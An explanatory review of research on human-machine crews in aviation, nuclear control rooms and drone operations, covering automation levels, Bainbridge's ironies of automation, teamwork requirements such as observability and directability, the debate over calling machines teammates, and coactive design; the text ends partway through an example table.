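# Machines as cooperative teammates for human operators: leadership, trust, predictability and situation awareness

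## How machines came to share the work of operating crews

A human-machine crew is one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other to reach a shared operational goal. Such crews run power stations, fly aircraft and drones, and work in military command posts. Most of the research on them comes from human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with technical systems. Much of this research is older than the machines now in use.

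The operators in a nuclear reactor's control room are one such crew. When a pump stops or a pressure drifts, they follow a procedure, checking values, opening valves and skipping ahead if, for example, the water level is still falling. Software can take over part of this work by reading the plant's sensors and checking whether the condition for each step holds. In more automated designs, it also sends commands to the valves and pumps, pausing at set points until an operator tells it to continue. Operators who used to carry out the procedure themselves now follow the software's progress through it.

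A three-person crew flies a drone from the ground. A navigator plans the route, a pilot controls height, speed and heading, and a photographer takes pictures of the targets. The pilot needs the navigator's restrictions for the next waypoint, and the photographer needs the pilot to hold a height and speed that suit the camera. In an experimental version of this crew, a computer program called the synthetic teammate replaces the pilot and exchanges typed messages with the two people. It has to request the information it lacks and respond when the photographer wants to fly lower, without a procedure that lists its actions minute by minute.

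The procedure software is *automation*, a machine that carries out a function a person could perform, within rules fixed in advance. The program in the pilot's seat is an *autonomous agent*, a machine with its own role in the crew and some freedom to choose its actions. The border between the two is not firm. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee's review of the field for the US Air Force, defines it by whether a system can respond to situations nobody programmed for or anticipated. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) doubted that the difference lies in the machine, since all these machines run algorithms, and argued that it depends on how the person working with them sees them. Many of the "agents" in experiments would fail the committee's test, because they followed scripts or a hidden person played them.

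### From direct control to supervisory control

Remote machinery used to copy its operator's movements. Technicians handled radioactive material in shielded cells from behind thick glass, using mechanical arms that moved as their hands did. This method fails if the arm is on the moon, because a radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back. An operator who moves the arm and waits for the picture to change will overshoot, correct too late and set the arm swinging. Engineers therefore proposed *supervisory control*, in which a computer at the far end would control the arm for short periods on its own, while the person set goals, watched, and stepped in when necessary.

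Murky water and poor communications posed similar problems on the seabed, and *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers might share work there. A manipulator arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the same period shared simple tasks with its operator in this way. To have it unscrew a nut, the operator guided the gripper onto the nut by hand and pressed a button to record the position. He then entered a short program that told the arm to grip, make half a turn and pull. If the arm met more than a set force when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm repeated the sequence. Otherwise, the nut was free and the arm returned control to him. He could also take back control at any time by pulling on the stick.

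His job has changed here. He teaches, starts and watches, and his hands are idle for most of the task.

### Degrees of automation

People cite Sheridan and Verplank's report today mainly for its scale of ten levels, which describes who does what when a decision comes up. In the form that later became standard it runs roughly as follows:

1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer lists the options.
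3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
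10. The computer decides and acts, and leaves the person out.

The step from level 5 to level 6 looks small but matters a great deal, because an operator who is looking elsewhere no longer blocks the action.

A single number can't show when a machine does nearly all of one part of a task and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. The collision-warning system in an airliner picks up signals from nearby aircraft (acquisition), computes whether their paths will cross the airliner's (analysis) and tells the pilots to climb or descend (decision). In most airliners a pilot then flies the manoeuvre, so the system has a high level of automation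 in the first three stages and a low level in the fourth. The *degree of automation* is how much of the whole task the machine performs.

These models have lasted as a vocabulary for describing machines, but they are less reliable for predicting what operators will do with those machines. In a 2018 exchange over the evidence, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with a fellow researcher, David Kaber, that the models may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, and that their predictions often fail to match what observers see in practice. They wanted research to move from constrained laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real plants face.

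### Mental models, situation awareness and trust

A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a machine or process behaves. For example, a pilot may believe that the autopilot always levels off at the altitude she has selected. If it does so only in some modes, her model has a gap, which she will discover when she uses a different mode.

*Situation awareness* means understanding what is going on at the moment, and the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels. A reactor operator sees that the water level in a steam generator is dropping (perception). He works out that a feedwater valve has stuck partly closed (comprehension), and he expects the low level to shut down the reactor within minutes (projection). Each level depends on the one before it, but an operator can have the first without the others.

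Lyons and colleagues, following research on organisations, define *trust* as the willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects a good outcome. A pilot trusts the autopilot in this sense when she lets it fly an approach in fog while she works the radio. Whether she should trust it depends on how reliable it is in fog.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of how supervisory control affects the supervisor. It begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him from the system. They automate every task they can work out how to automate, and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, whether or not people do them well.

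The operator's remaining duties are usually to watch the automation and to take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined what each duty demands.

Operators need practice to take over a plant from automatic control. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions, and the output changes smoothly, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner when he takes over. He also needs a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm does not have that time, and he needs more than average skill because something has probably gone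 wrong.

Monitoring is hardly easier, because vigilance experiments had shown decades earlier that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can do the watching for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still, because engineers installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can, so no person can verify its work in real time. Automation can also hide a developing fault, since a controller that keeps correcting for a drifting variable hides the trend until the drift is beyond control.

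Bainbridge also worried that manual skills would be lost over time. Most of the people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had previously run plants by hand, and the plants depended on skills that the next generation would not have. She discussed modest remedies: a short period of manual control in each shift, simulator practice where that was impossible, and machines that "fail obviously". She concluded that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the largest investment in training.

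Bainbridge's argument rests on other people's studies, and in some of them people performed better with automation. In one study she cites, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. She concluded that computer help is best used when workload is high. Chu and Rouse had already tried a version of this in 1979, with a computer that took over decisions once enough tasks had queued up for the operator. That approach grew into adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the work changes with the operator's condition. In *Human-automation interaction research*, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) count it among the main lines of work in the field's history.

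The core of the argument has held up well. Nearly forty years later, the National Academies committee still listed loss of manual skill and supervising operators falling out of the loop among the known effects of automation, and expected both to persist with AI. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to human factors itself. Training, procedures and automation all aim to reduce variation in what people do, yet few of them would work if people did not adapt what they do to each case. Bainbridge had also noticed part of this, remarking that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

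### Trouble without a malfunction

Bainbridge was mostly concerned with automation that fails, but by the 1990s airline crews were also having trouble with automation that worked. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) combined their own simulator studies with surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. Pilots everywhere asked much the same questions about their cockpits: "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do that?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

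Woods and Sarter called these episodes automation surprises. A typical one starts when a pilot makes an entry that would be right in another mode, or when the system changes mode by itself in response to its sensors. The crew then expects the machine to do something other than what it is set to do, and nothing on the displays makes the difference stand out. The crew usually discovers the difference when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend or goes through its target altitude. By then there may be little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found that the risk was greatest when a machine acted without an immediately preceding instruction, its users had gaps in their mental models of it, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

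All of this can happen without any component failing. Manufacturers could truthfully reply that the system had "performed as designed", and some blamed the crashes on erratic pilots. Woods and Sarter thought this missed the point. Their clearest case is an autopilot that holds an aircraft level while ice builds up on a wing or an engine loses power. The aircraft looks steady to the crew even as the autopilot corrects more and more. When the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority, the crew has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. A human co-pilot would have mentioned much earlier that the controls were getting heavy, or the captain would have seen him working at them. The autopilot did its flying task well but didn't show the crew how much it was correcting, which a colleague would have done almost without thinking.

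Coordination also takes more work when something goes wrong. As events speed up and become less familiar, people have more to monitor and more to tell each other. A machine that takes effort to instruct adds to their workload when they are busiest.

Woods and Sarter found that most breakdowns had no serious consequences, largely because crews knew the quirks of their machines and worked around them. They left it to future data to show whether such accidents were becoming a larger share of the risk. They had good evidence on how surprises arise but much less on how often they occur. Their work still changed how the problem was diagnosed. If the fault lies in the coordination between pilots and machine, neither making the autopilot more reliable nor reprimanding the pilot will fix it.

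### Crew resource management and the electronic crew member

Coordination failures between people were already familiar in aviation. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other two men in the cockpit knew that fuel was low but did not make this clear to him. NASA held a workshop on accidents of this type in 1979, and airlines began to teach what became *crew resource management*, in which captains learn to ask for information and share out the work, and junior members learn to speak up. The training focuses on the performance of the crew as a whole and treats everything in the cockpit as a resource for the crew. In the same years, manufacturers designed new airliners to fly without a flight engineer and gave much of that job to computers. The natural next question was whether the computers should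 also behave like members of a crew.

Military laboratories also set out to build an electronic colleague, because the pilot of a single-seat fighter has nobody to share the work with. The best-known attempt was Pilot's Associate, a programme of the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes a network of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, which would help the pilot manage information and control the aircraft. The programme was also meant to give DARPA a way to test its AI research. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, describe five subsystems. One assessed the situation outside the aircraft, another assessed the state of the aircraft itself, two made plans, and the fifth handled communication with the pilot.

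That fifth part distinguishes the associate from an autopilot. Geddes and Hammer (1990) explained that the associate was meant to give advice in air combat without stopping to question the pilot, and to fit its responses to that pilot's style of flying. The US Army's later Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate took the same approach for helicopter crews. It estimated what the crew intended, then chose display pages, removed clutter and reassigned tasks to match. In Germany, *The crew assistant military aircraft CAMA* proposed a system that would interpret the flight situation for itself, in light of the crew's goals.

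Pohlmann and Payne (1988), in *Pilot's Associate Demonstration One*, reported prototypes of four expert systems that ran with a flight simulator, which shows that the parts could be connected. *User acceptance of an intelligent user interface* reports pilots' opinions of the helicopter system after full simulated missions. These opinions are useful, but they don't settle whether a crew flies better with an associate than without one.

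The idea of the machine as an associate spread more widely than the machines themselves. German, British and American military researchers held workshops on the "human-electronic crew" from 1988 onwards. The second workshop produced *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), whose subtitle is a question about whether the team is maturing. The mood was more wary at the third, in Cambridge in 1994, and Taylor and Reising (1995) put the question "Can We Trust the Team?" on the cover of their volume, also called *The Human-Electronic Crew*. In industry, *Abnormal Situation Management* describes plans by Honeywell, seven large petrochemical companies and two software firms to bring the associate idea into plant control rooms, in a programme worth $16.6 million over three and a half years.

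Lyons and colleagues show what the word "teammate" adds by comparing an autopilot with an autonomous drone. A pilot sets an autopilot's heading and altitude much as she would pick a floor in a lift, although her life depends on it. If she learned that a drone would replace her wingman on a dangerous mission, she would probably recoil. She would want to know whether it would help her when she needed it, whether it understood the threats as she did, and whether they could communicate enough to keep up when the task changed.

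## What the proposed teamwork models require of a machine

A pilot flying beside a drone needs to know what it is doing and whether she can change that. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) bases its design advice on these two needs, and later lists of requirements for machine crew members have kept both.

### Observability and directability

Woods and Sarter had already objected to blaming pilots for this kind of trouble. Woods and Christoffersen added that many systems work only because their operators are resourceful enough to cope with machines that neither communicate nor cooperate. They wanted designers to build in two properties from the start.

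*Observability* is the extent to which others can see a team member's state, intentions and progress. Suppose a drone's display reads "AUTO". The operator knows that the drone is flying, but not that it is turning north to avoid a storm, or that it will then descend below the height the photographer needs. A list of settings leaves operators to work out for themselves what the machine is doing and will do next in relation to the process it controls. Christoffersen and Woods wanted operators to be able to see this.

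*Directability* is the extent to which others can redirect a team member's actions during the work. An operator can switch off most automation, but she then has to take over the whole task at once, often at a bad moment. A directable drone would let her forbid a descent without changing the rest of the route. She can only do this in time if she expects the descent, so a designer gains little by providing directability or predictability without the other.

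### The agreement to work together

Two years later the psychologist Gary Klein and four colleagues, including Woods, set out a longer list of requirements. They began with what they called joint activity, an extended series of actions by people who coordinate with one another. In their account, the participants have to agree to work together, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain common ground.

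Klein and colleagues called the agreement between team members the Basic Compact. It is usually unspoken, and the members have to keep renewing it. Each accepts the shared goal, gives up some short-term interests for it, and helps to repair misunderstandings. Anyone who intends to drop out has to tell the others. Klein and colleagues compared this to traffic, where drivers rely on each other to follow the rules. A driver rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to break them, and turns on the hazard lights to warn others that the car is less predictable than usual.

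*Common ground* is the knowledge and assumptions that crew members share and know they share. If the pilot and the photographer have both read that a target has moved, but neither knows the other has read it, one of them still has to call and check. With enough common ground, crew members can nod instead of speaking a sentence. The National Academies' 2014 chapter *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* includes in common ground what people know about each other before they start, such as their training and habits.

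Klein and colleagues observed an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether a member of his staff had noticed it. He had to do an aide's job and call to check, because the display did not show who had seen the event.

### Ten challenges for a machine

From these requirements Klein and colleagues derived ten challenges for anyone who wants to build a machine that works as part of a crew. In a control room or a drone crew, they would look something like this:

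1. *Joining the compact.* The machine has to take on the crew's goals and its own role, and warn the others when it can no longer do its part. A navigation program that loses its satellite signal reports this at once, before its estimate of the drone's position has drifted.
2. *Modelling the others.* It has to keep track of what people intend and whether they are in difficulty. Procedure software registers that an operator has gone back to the same step three times and may be stuck.
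3. *Mutual predictability.* A drone that always turns right to avoid other aircraft lets its crew plan around the turn. It also has to anticipate the crew, for example by expecting the photographer to want a steady course near a target.
4. *Directability.* A commander orders an unmanned patrol vehicle to stay out of a village, and the limit takes effect without anyone rewriting its code.
5. *Showing status and intentions.* The flight computer shows that it will begin to descend in two minutes, and what will trigger the descent.
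6. *Interpreting signals.* The pilot's answers become short and hurried. The machine treats this as a sign that she is busy and holds back a routine question.
7. *Negotiating goals.* The photographer wants to fly lower, which would use fuel reserved for the last target. The machine sets out the conflict and changes its plan once the crew has decided which target matters more.
8. *Planning together.* Planning software offers a draft route, takes the crew's corrections, and revises the route again when one drone turns back early.
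9. *Managing attention.* Forty alarms follow a pump failure. The software brings the falling water level to the front and keeps minor faults in the background.
10. *Controlling the cost of coordination.* A program that asks for approval of every valve movement can take more of the operator's time than it saves, so it groups the routine ones into a single request.

Meeting one of these challenges can make another harder to meet. A machine that adapts to its operator's working style is harder to predict, and the operator may become reluctant to change her own habits when the machine might change too. Status messages help her follow what the machine is doing, but they take time to read. Designers often add an alarm that sounds when a value crosses a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues pointed out that in practice such alarms tend to come too early, and so interrupt too often, or too late to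 be useful.

One proposed remedy was to let people set explicit limits, called policies, on what the machine may do in a given situation, and tighten or relax them while it runs. Policies help with predictability as well as directability, since the crew can at least rule out some actions. They help much less with challenges such as interpreting a pause or negotiating a goal, which depend on how well the machine understands the people around it.

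Klein and colleagues didn't think any machine available in 2004, or any expected soon, could fully enter a Basic Compact. They imagined that future machines might take part as a young child or a novice does, interpreting things literally and with little sense of what others need. Their argument draws on research into how people coordinate and on problems that others had observed in cockpits. They give good reasons for each of the ten challenges, but no experiment they draw on compares a crew whose machine meets all ten with one whose machine doesn't.

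Ten years later, the National Academies adopted predictability, common ground and directability as requirements, and repeated two of Klein's questions that still had no good answer: how a machine can detect that a colleague is in trouble but has not yet failed, and when it should report that it is approaching its own limits. The second question is pressing because automation tends to be brittle. An overloaded program may work normally until it suddenly stops, whereas an overloaded person usually gets worse gradually, which gives colleagues time to notice and help.

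### Principles for nuclear control rooms

O'Hara and Higgins adapted such ideas to commercial nuclear power and arrived at nine principles, which *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) lists in a table. First, automation should meet an operational need, fit into the plant's working practices and leave room for ordinary variation. Designers should decide which team member may make or overrule a given decision (the *locus of authority*), and in general that should be the operators. They should also divide the work so that the crew as a whole performs well. This can mean giving people tasks that a machine could do, so that they keep the skills they will need if it fails.

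Three principles concern what operators know. Operators should understand the automation's goals, abilities and limits, which is easier when the automation is simpler. They should have *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches the machine's reliability in the current situation. O'Hara and Higgins specified that operators should know when they can rely on the automation, when they need to watch it more closely, and when its performance is unacceptable. Operators should also be able to follow its progress, its reasoning and any difficulties it has had, especially when the division of responsibilities changes.

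The remaining principles cover the interface and failures. Operators need ways to redirect the automation and to take over all or part of its work. The automation should take little effort to set up and communicate with, and its messages should show how important they are. When something goes wrong, the displays should help the crew tell whether the fault lies in the automation or in the plant equipment connected to it. An operator who sees a valve close unexpectedly must respond differently if the procedure software closed it than if the valve itself failed. The automation should also warn operators when they seem about to make an error.

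Much of this overlaps with Klein's list, but the Basic Compact and negotiation over goals are missing. The headings in the table place obligations on the designer, the operators, the interface or the team, but never on the machine as a team member. This suits a reactor, where operators hold licences that a machine can't hold. It also lets a designer apply the principles without deciding whether the machine is a teammate.

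### What does not carry over from human teams

Joe and colleagues suspected that designers had been relying on a simplified picture of human teamwork. They reviewed research on human teams, including control-room crews, drew seven principles from it, and compared each principle with the limits that other researchers had found in automation.

| What good human teams do | What limited automation in 2014 |
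| --- | --- |
| Believe in working as a team | An appeal to team spirit does not change what a program does, and a program has no sense of responsibility |
| Communicate effectively | People have to fit their messages to the program's formats, and it interrupts them clumsily |
| Have good leadership | The quality of leadership makes no difference to a program, and a program in charge would probably not raise people's morale or confidence |
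| Monitor performance and give feedback | People and programs have trouble anticipating each other's intentions and actions |
| Coordinate and help one another | A program has little ability to tell when a person needs help, or to adapt to situations outside its programming |
| Know which personal and outside factors affect the team | A program does not feel anxiety or time pressure as people do, and interacting with it can add to their workload |
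| Know that each member has a different mental model | People and programs have difficulty reaching a shared understanding |

Joe and colleagues concluded that many of the principles do not transfer, mainly because machines lack the "soft" qualities that human teams rely on. Operators know this and try to compensate, but struggle to find new ways of working that suit the machine.

An earlier study by Roth and O'Hara shows how a machine can also disturb teamwork between people. They observed crews on a training simulator after a utility had introduced procedure software for emergencies. The software reduced the work of managing the procedure so much that one person could do it. The other operators had little to do except for occasional actions the supervisor requested. They felt *out of the loop*, meaning that they had lost track of the process because a machine was running it, and were unsure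 what they should be doing. Neither the designers nor the plant staff had expected this. The software worked as intended, but using the old procedure had also kept the whole crew informed, and nobody had listed that among the procedure's functions.

The table combines different kinds of limit. Better software could remove the fixed message formats, which belonged to the software of the time, but it would not give a machine a sense of responsibility. A program's lack of anxiety may even be an advantage, and Joe and colleagues noted that machines don't necessarily share the frailties behind most problems in human teams. They did not regard their conclusion as a "showstopper". They wanted designers to write requirements for machines to imitate what a good colleague does where possible, and to find another way to get the same result where it isn't. For example, a machine with no sense of responsibility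 for catching errors can still compare every valve position with the procedure.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

People who call a machine a teammate may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the machine resembles a human colleague, that people treat it as one, or that crews work better when designers build in teamwork functions, such as showing what the machine will do next.

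In 2007, Groom and Nass argued that robots fall short of what research on human teams expects of a member, because they lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. People might therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them from the team. Groom and Nass recommended that designers consider other ways to organise groups of people and robots.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, went further and stated that "computers are not teammates". He traced the mistake of treating them as teammates to scales such as Sheridan and Verplank's, on which more automation seems to mean less human control, and he replaced the single scale with two dimensions, automation and human control. A surgical robot is highly automated, yet it gives the surgeon finer control over an incision than she would have by hand. An airbag is also highly automated but gives the driver no control,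 which is appropriate because there is no time to use it. Shneiderman wanted high levels of both automation and human control for most complex tasks, and he thought designers would achieve this sooner if they stopped imagining the computer as a partner.

Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS flight-control software depended on a single sensor. The manual did not describe the software, and pilots had no training in overriding it. Shneiderman blames designers who believed that their autonomous system could not fail. The case would also support Christoffersen and Woods's argument, since the crews could neither see what the machine was doing nor easily redirect it.

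Lyons and colleagues defend the idea of a machine teammate, but only for some machines. They say a team of people and autonomous machines needs five things. The machine must have enough agency to act on its own, it must communicate, and its communication must make its intentions clear. The members must share mental models of the task and of each other's strengths and roles, and they must depend on one another. A factory robot that passes parts to a worker is highly interdependent with him, but he can work with it smoothly without attributing human qualities to it. Paro, a robot seal that keeps people company, draws a strong social response although it has hardly any autonomy. A drone wingman differs from both. Lyons and colleagues hypothesize that a pilot who depends closely on one will have to credit it with something like good intentions, because otherwise she will spend the mission checking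 on it and second-guessing it.

The disagreement is about machines like the wingman. Shneiderman's most convincing examples are machines that follow a person's hand movements, such as surgical robots, or that do a standard task in a standard setting, such as lifts. He accepts that complex tasks in changing conditions, where he wants both high human control and high automation, are still at the frontier of research. So he has a goal for the wingman but not yet a design. No machine that Lyons and colleagues describe fully meets their requirements either.

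*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) provides better evidence that people treat machines as teammates. In the study, 56 students ranked twelve items by their value for survival in a desert, exchanged views with a computer about each one, and then ranked them again. The experimenters told half the students that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation, and told the rest that only their own work would count. They also varied the label, so that some students belonged to a "blue team" with the "blue computer" while others were individuals working with a green one.

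The label made no difference, but the students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, rated the computer's information as better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings further towards the computer's. The computer's text was identical for everyone, and its rankings were a fixed rearrangement of each student's own first attempt, so the item a student had put second always came fifth. The students had therefore moved towards a ranking that was not based on any knowledge of deserts. Nass and colleagues thought designers could make use of team feeling. In a control room this feeling would also be a hazard, because an operator who feels like the machine's teammate may accept its advice more readily whether or not the advice is good.

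This was a scripted program in a session of about 50 minutes, and the stakes for the students were far lower than in a reactor. Outside the laboratory, people's views are more divided. Lyons and colleagues report a survey in which about a third of workers who used technology they considered intelligent called it a teammate. In a later study, people read stories about machines with more or fewer of the qualities of a teammate. They reported more commitment to machines that depended on them, communicated richly and focused on the team, though none of them had worked with these machines.

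The third claim is the most useful to a designer and doesn't depend on the other two. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that a more intelligent machine needs more skill at working with people. Lyons and colleagues mention an experiment in which operators accepted a planner's proposal to reroute a drone twice as often when they could see its reasons. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the proposals are good. Shneiderman is closer to his opponents on this third claim than his language suggests, because people can't steer a highly automated device unless it shows them what it is doing.

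Some writers have looked for a less loaded word than "teammate". An article in Communications of the ACM defends "co-pilot" because a co-pilot understands part of the task while the pilot keeps the wider view. The word can still affect how people behave. If it encourages operators to expect a colleague's judgement from a machine that has none, it makes the calibration that O'Hara and Higgins asked for harder to achieve.

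### Handlers and their animals

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, looks for a model outside human teams. He is mainly concerned with opaque military AI, where nobody can follow how the system gets from input to output. He suggests that soldiers think of such a system at first as they would a combat assault dog, and of themselves as its handlers. The system is not a person, but it is more than a tool because its operators can't be certain what it will do.

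He rejects two other comparisons. Some writers have likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, which in his view suggests far too much unpredictability and brings in the moral wrong of using children in war. Others prefer the centaur, half human and half horse, but that image fuses the person and the machine, and so hides the main worry that the machine may do something its operator never intended. A dog can be highly trained and reliable and still act against its handler's wishes.

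In this comparison, trust also doesn't depend on technical understanding. A handler can sense when her dog is about to misbehave without knowing how its brain works. Wood thinks operators of opaque machines need the same familiarity and can't get it from a finished product. He would bring them in while engineers are still training the system, so they see which mistakes it makes and learn its limits by trying to trick or break it. After a mission, they would help diagnose its faults and have a say in how engineers retrain it. In the field, the handler decides whether to "take off the leash" and is responsible for what follows.

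Wood also examines where the analogy with animals fails. A fault in networked software can spread across many vehicles at once, whereas a frightened dog's mistake is confined to one place. Handlers also have to watch for different signs, because machines go wrong through programming errors, bad training data or enemy interference rather than fear or frenzy. Soldiers can also become dangerously attached to machines. Wood repeats reports from more than 15 years ago of a bomb-disposal soldier who brought in his damaged robot with tears in his eyes, and of another who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover one, although armies buy such robots to spare soldiers those risks. He suggests pairing the handler with the software and loading it into a vehicle only before a mission, so that the handler keeps the same partner if the vehicle is lost.

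The proposal is good on training, which most of the other models leave until the machine is finished. It is weaker on the limits of familiarity. Wood concedes that a handler needs some technical knowledge as well as familiarity to predict an animal well. Retraining can also change a machine's behaviour far more abruptly than a dog's temperament changes, making some of what the handler has learned obsolete. Wood wants handlers eventually to see the machine as a collaborator while understanding that it is not, or not yet, an agent. The desert experiment with students suggests that this balance will be hard to keep. His argument is philosophical, and he calls for empirical research on how real human-machine teams perform.

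### Which limits from 2014 remain

The machines that Joe and colleagues described were poor at conversation. According to the National Academies, Google's voice search had an error rate of 17 percent at the time, and a Carnegie Mellon University system had an error rate of 68 percent in one project outside the laboratory. Siri and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, interpreted each utterance in isolation.

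Language models have removed the most rigid of these constraints. An operator can now make a request in ordinary words, refer back to something said earlier and ask a follow-up question. Wood counts such models among the everyday tools of business in 2026. But communication, as Joe and colleagues meant it, also requires the machine to pick a good moment to speak and work out what a busy operator needs to hear. A machine that speaks fluently may still be unable to do this, and only trials with working crews would show whether it does.

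The change in flexibility is harder to judge. Wood defines artificial intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system can respond to situations its programmers never considered, but he argues that this adaptability also makes some unpredictability likely to remain, and even an experienced handler can't be sure how the system will behave in a new environment. Older automation often didn't respond outside its programmed limits, whereas a newer machine may continue with apparent confidence when its response is wrong, which can be harder for a crew to notice.

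Shared understanding may have become more difficult. Wood expects systems to become more opaque as they grow more advanced. A machine could explain itself in plain language, but he warns that some of its explanations will be wrong or misleading, and that operators who discover this may trust it less than if it had offered none.

Joe and colleagues (2014) and Wood (2026) both hold that designers can give automation the authority to act but that people always keep the responsibility. A language model can produce an apology or declare its commitment to the mission, but it has no licence, career or life to lose if the mission fails. Wood doubts that an AI system could be sincere, and expects some handlers to dismiss such displays as programming. He would make the handler responsible, which at least lets investigators identify a responsible person. This is fair to the handler only if she could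 see what the machine was about to do and had time to stop it.

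## Planning the division of work around mutual dependence

An operator who has to see what her machine is about to do needs specific information on her screen at a specific moment, and a control that still works when she needs it. Lists of teamwork requirements leave these details to engineers, and Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) thought this was why engineers had trouble using them. *Coactive Design* proposes a procedure that starts with the job and ends with a specification for displays and commands.

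### What a list of assignments leaves out

Designers have traditionally broken a job into tasks and given each one to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Paul Fitts and his colleagues took this approach in a famous 1951 list. A similar list in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* includes fast responses and deductive reasoning as strengths of machines, and inductive reasoning and judgement as strengths of people.

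Suppose a designer assigns a program to fly a drone and a photographer to take the pictures. Both may do their tasks well and the pictures may still be blurred, because the photographer sees the image shake but can't tell the program to slow down. The plan gives her no way to help with the flying because it isn't her task. Johnson and colleagues quote a remark from a textbook on organisations that if one takes the assignment of tasks literally, "problems of coordination are eliminated". Adaptive automation, which reassigns tasks during the work, has the same gap. Somebody must still decide what to reassign and when, and it is hard to predict how moving one task will affect the rest of the crew.

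Coactive design starts from *capacity*, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a crew member needs to do an activity competently alone. A robot may be able to find the refrigerator and pick up a can, but it lacks the capacity to fetch a drink if its battery is nearly empty. *Interdependence* is the set of relationships through which members make up for what each of them lacks, or help each other do better. Some of these relationships are "hard", meaning the work can't go ahead without them, as when a robot that can lift only 50 pounds needs help with something heavier. Others are "soft" and only make the work go better, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain or that he is running late. Johnson and colleagues had the impression that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft relationships, though they offer no measurements.

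Help also creates new needs. A guide dog helps a blind person get around, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. A designer who adds a helpful function therefore has to look again at everything connected to it.

### The procedure

Johnson and colleagues organise the work around a table, and call the exercise interdependence analysis. It has six steps:

1. Split the job into subtasks small enough to assess one at a time.
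2. List the capacities that each subtask needs, including sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting.
3. Set out the different ways the crew could do the subtask, with a different member performing it each time and the others supporting.
4. Rate each performer and each supporter. A performer may be able to do the subtask alone, do it with less than full reliability, do only part of it, or not do it at all. A supporter's help may be indispensable, make the result more reliable, make the work more efficient, or be impossible.
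5. Look for dependences: a member who lacks something another can supply, a shaky performer whom another can back up, or two members whose abilities overlap.
6. Choose which of these relationships to support. For each one, write down who must be able to observe what, who must be able to predict what, and who must be able to direct whom.

The designer then invents a display, signal or command that meets the requirements, and checks whether it disrupts any other relationship in the table. Johnson and colleagues admit that designing these will probably remain more art than science. They also warn against making everything visible and adjustable, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. The designer aims for just enough visibility and adjustability to support the chosen relationships.

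They illustrate the last step with a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. It could steer around obstacles but couldn't always tell whether one was passable. When in doubt, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer, and if no answer came in time, it decided for itself. The person had to see the obstacle (observability) and rely on the robot to ask before driving on (predictability), and the answer had to change what the robot did (directability). In Fong's scheme the person helped the robot, while coactive design also looks for ways a machine could help a person.

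### A drone crew photographs a target

In this simplified drone crew, the navigator has already entered the route with its height and speed limits, which leaves the flight program and the photographer. The ratings are hypothetical, whereas a real design team would base them on tests of the program and its users. A dash means the performer can't do the subtask at all, which rules out the arrangement.

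| Subtask | Capacity needed | Program performs | Photographer supports | Photographer performs | Program supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly to the target | Steer along the route | Can do it | No help possible | Cannot | – |
| Find the target in the image | Tell it from similar objects | Not fully reliable | More reliable | Can do it | More efficient |
| Choose height and speed for the picture | Know the camera's needs and the route's limits | Can do part | Indispensable | Can do part | Indispensable |
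| Hold height and speed | Control the aircraft | Can do it | More efficient | Cannot | – |
| Check the picture | Judge sharpness and content | Can do part | Indispensable | Not fully reliable | More reliable |

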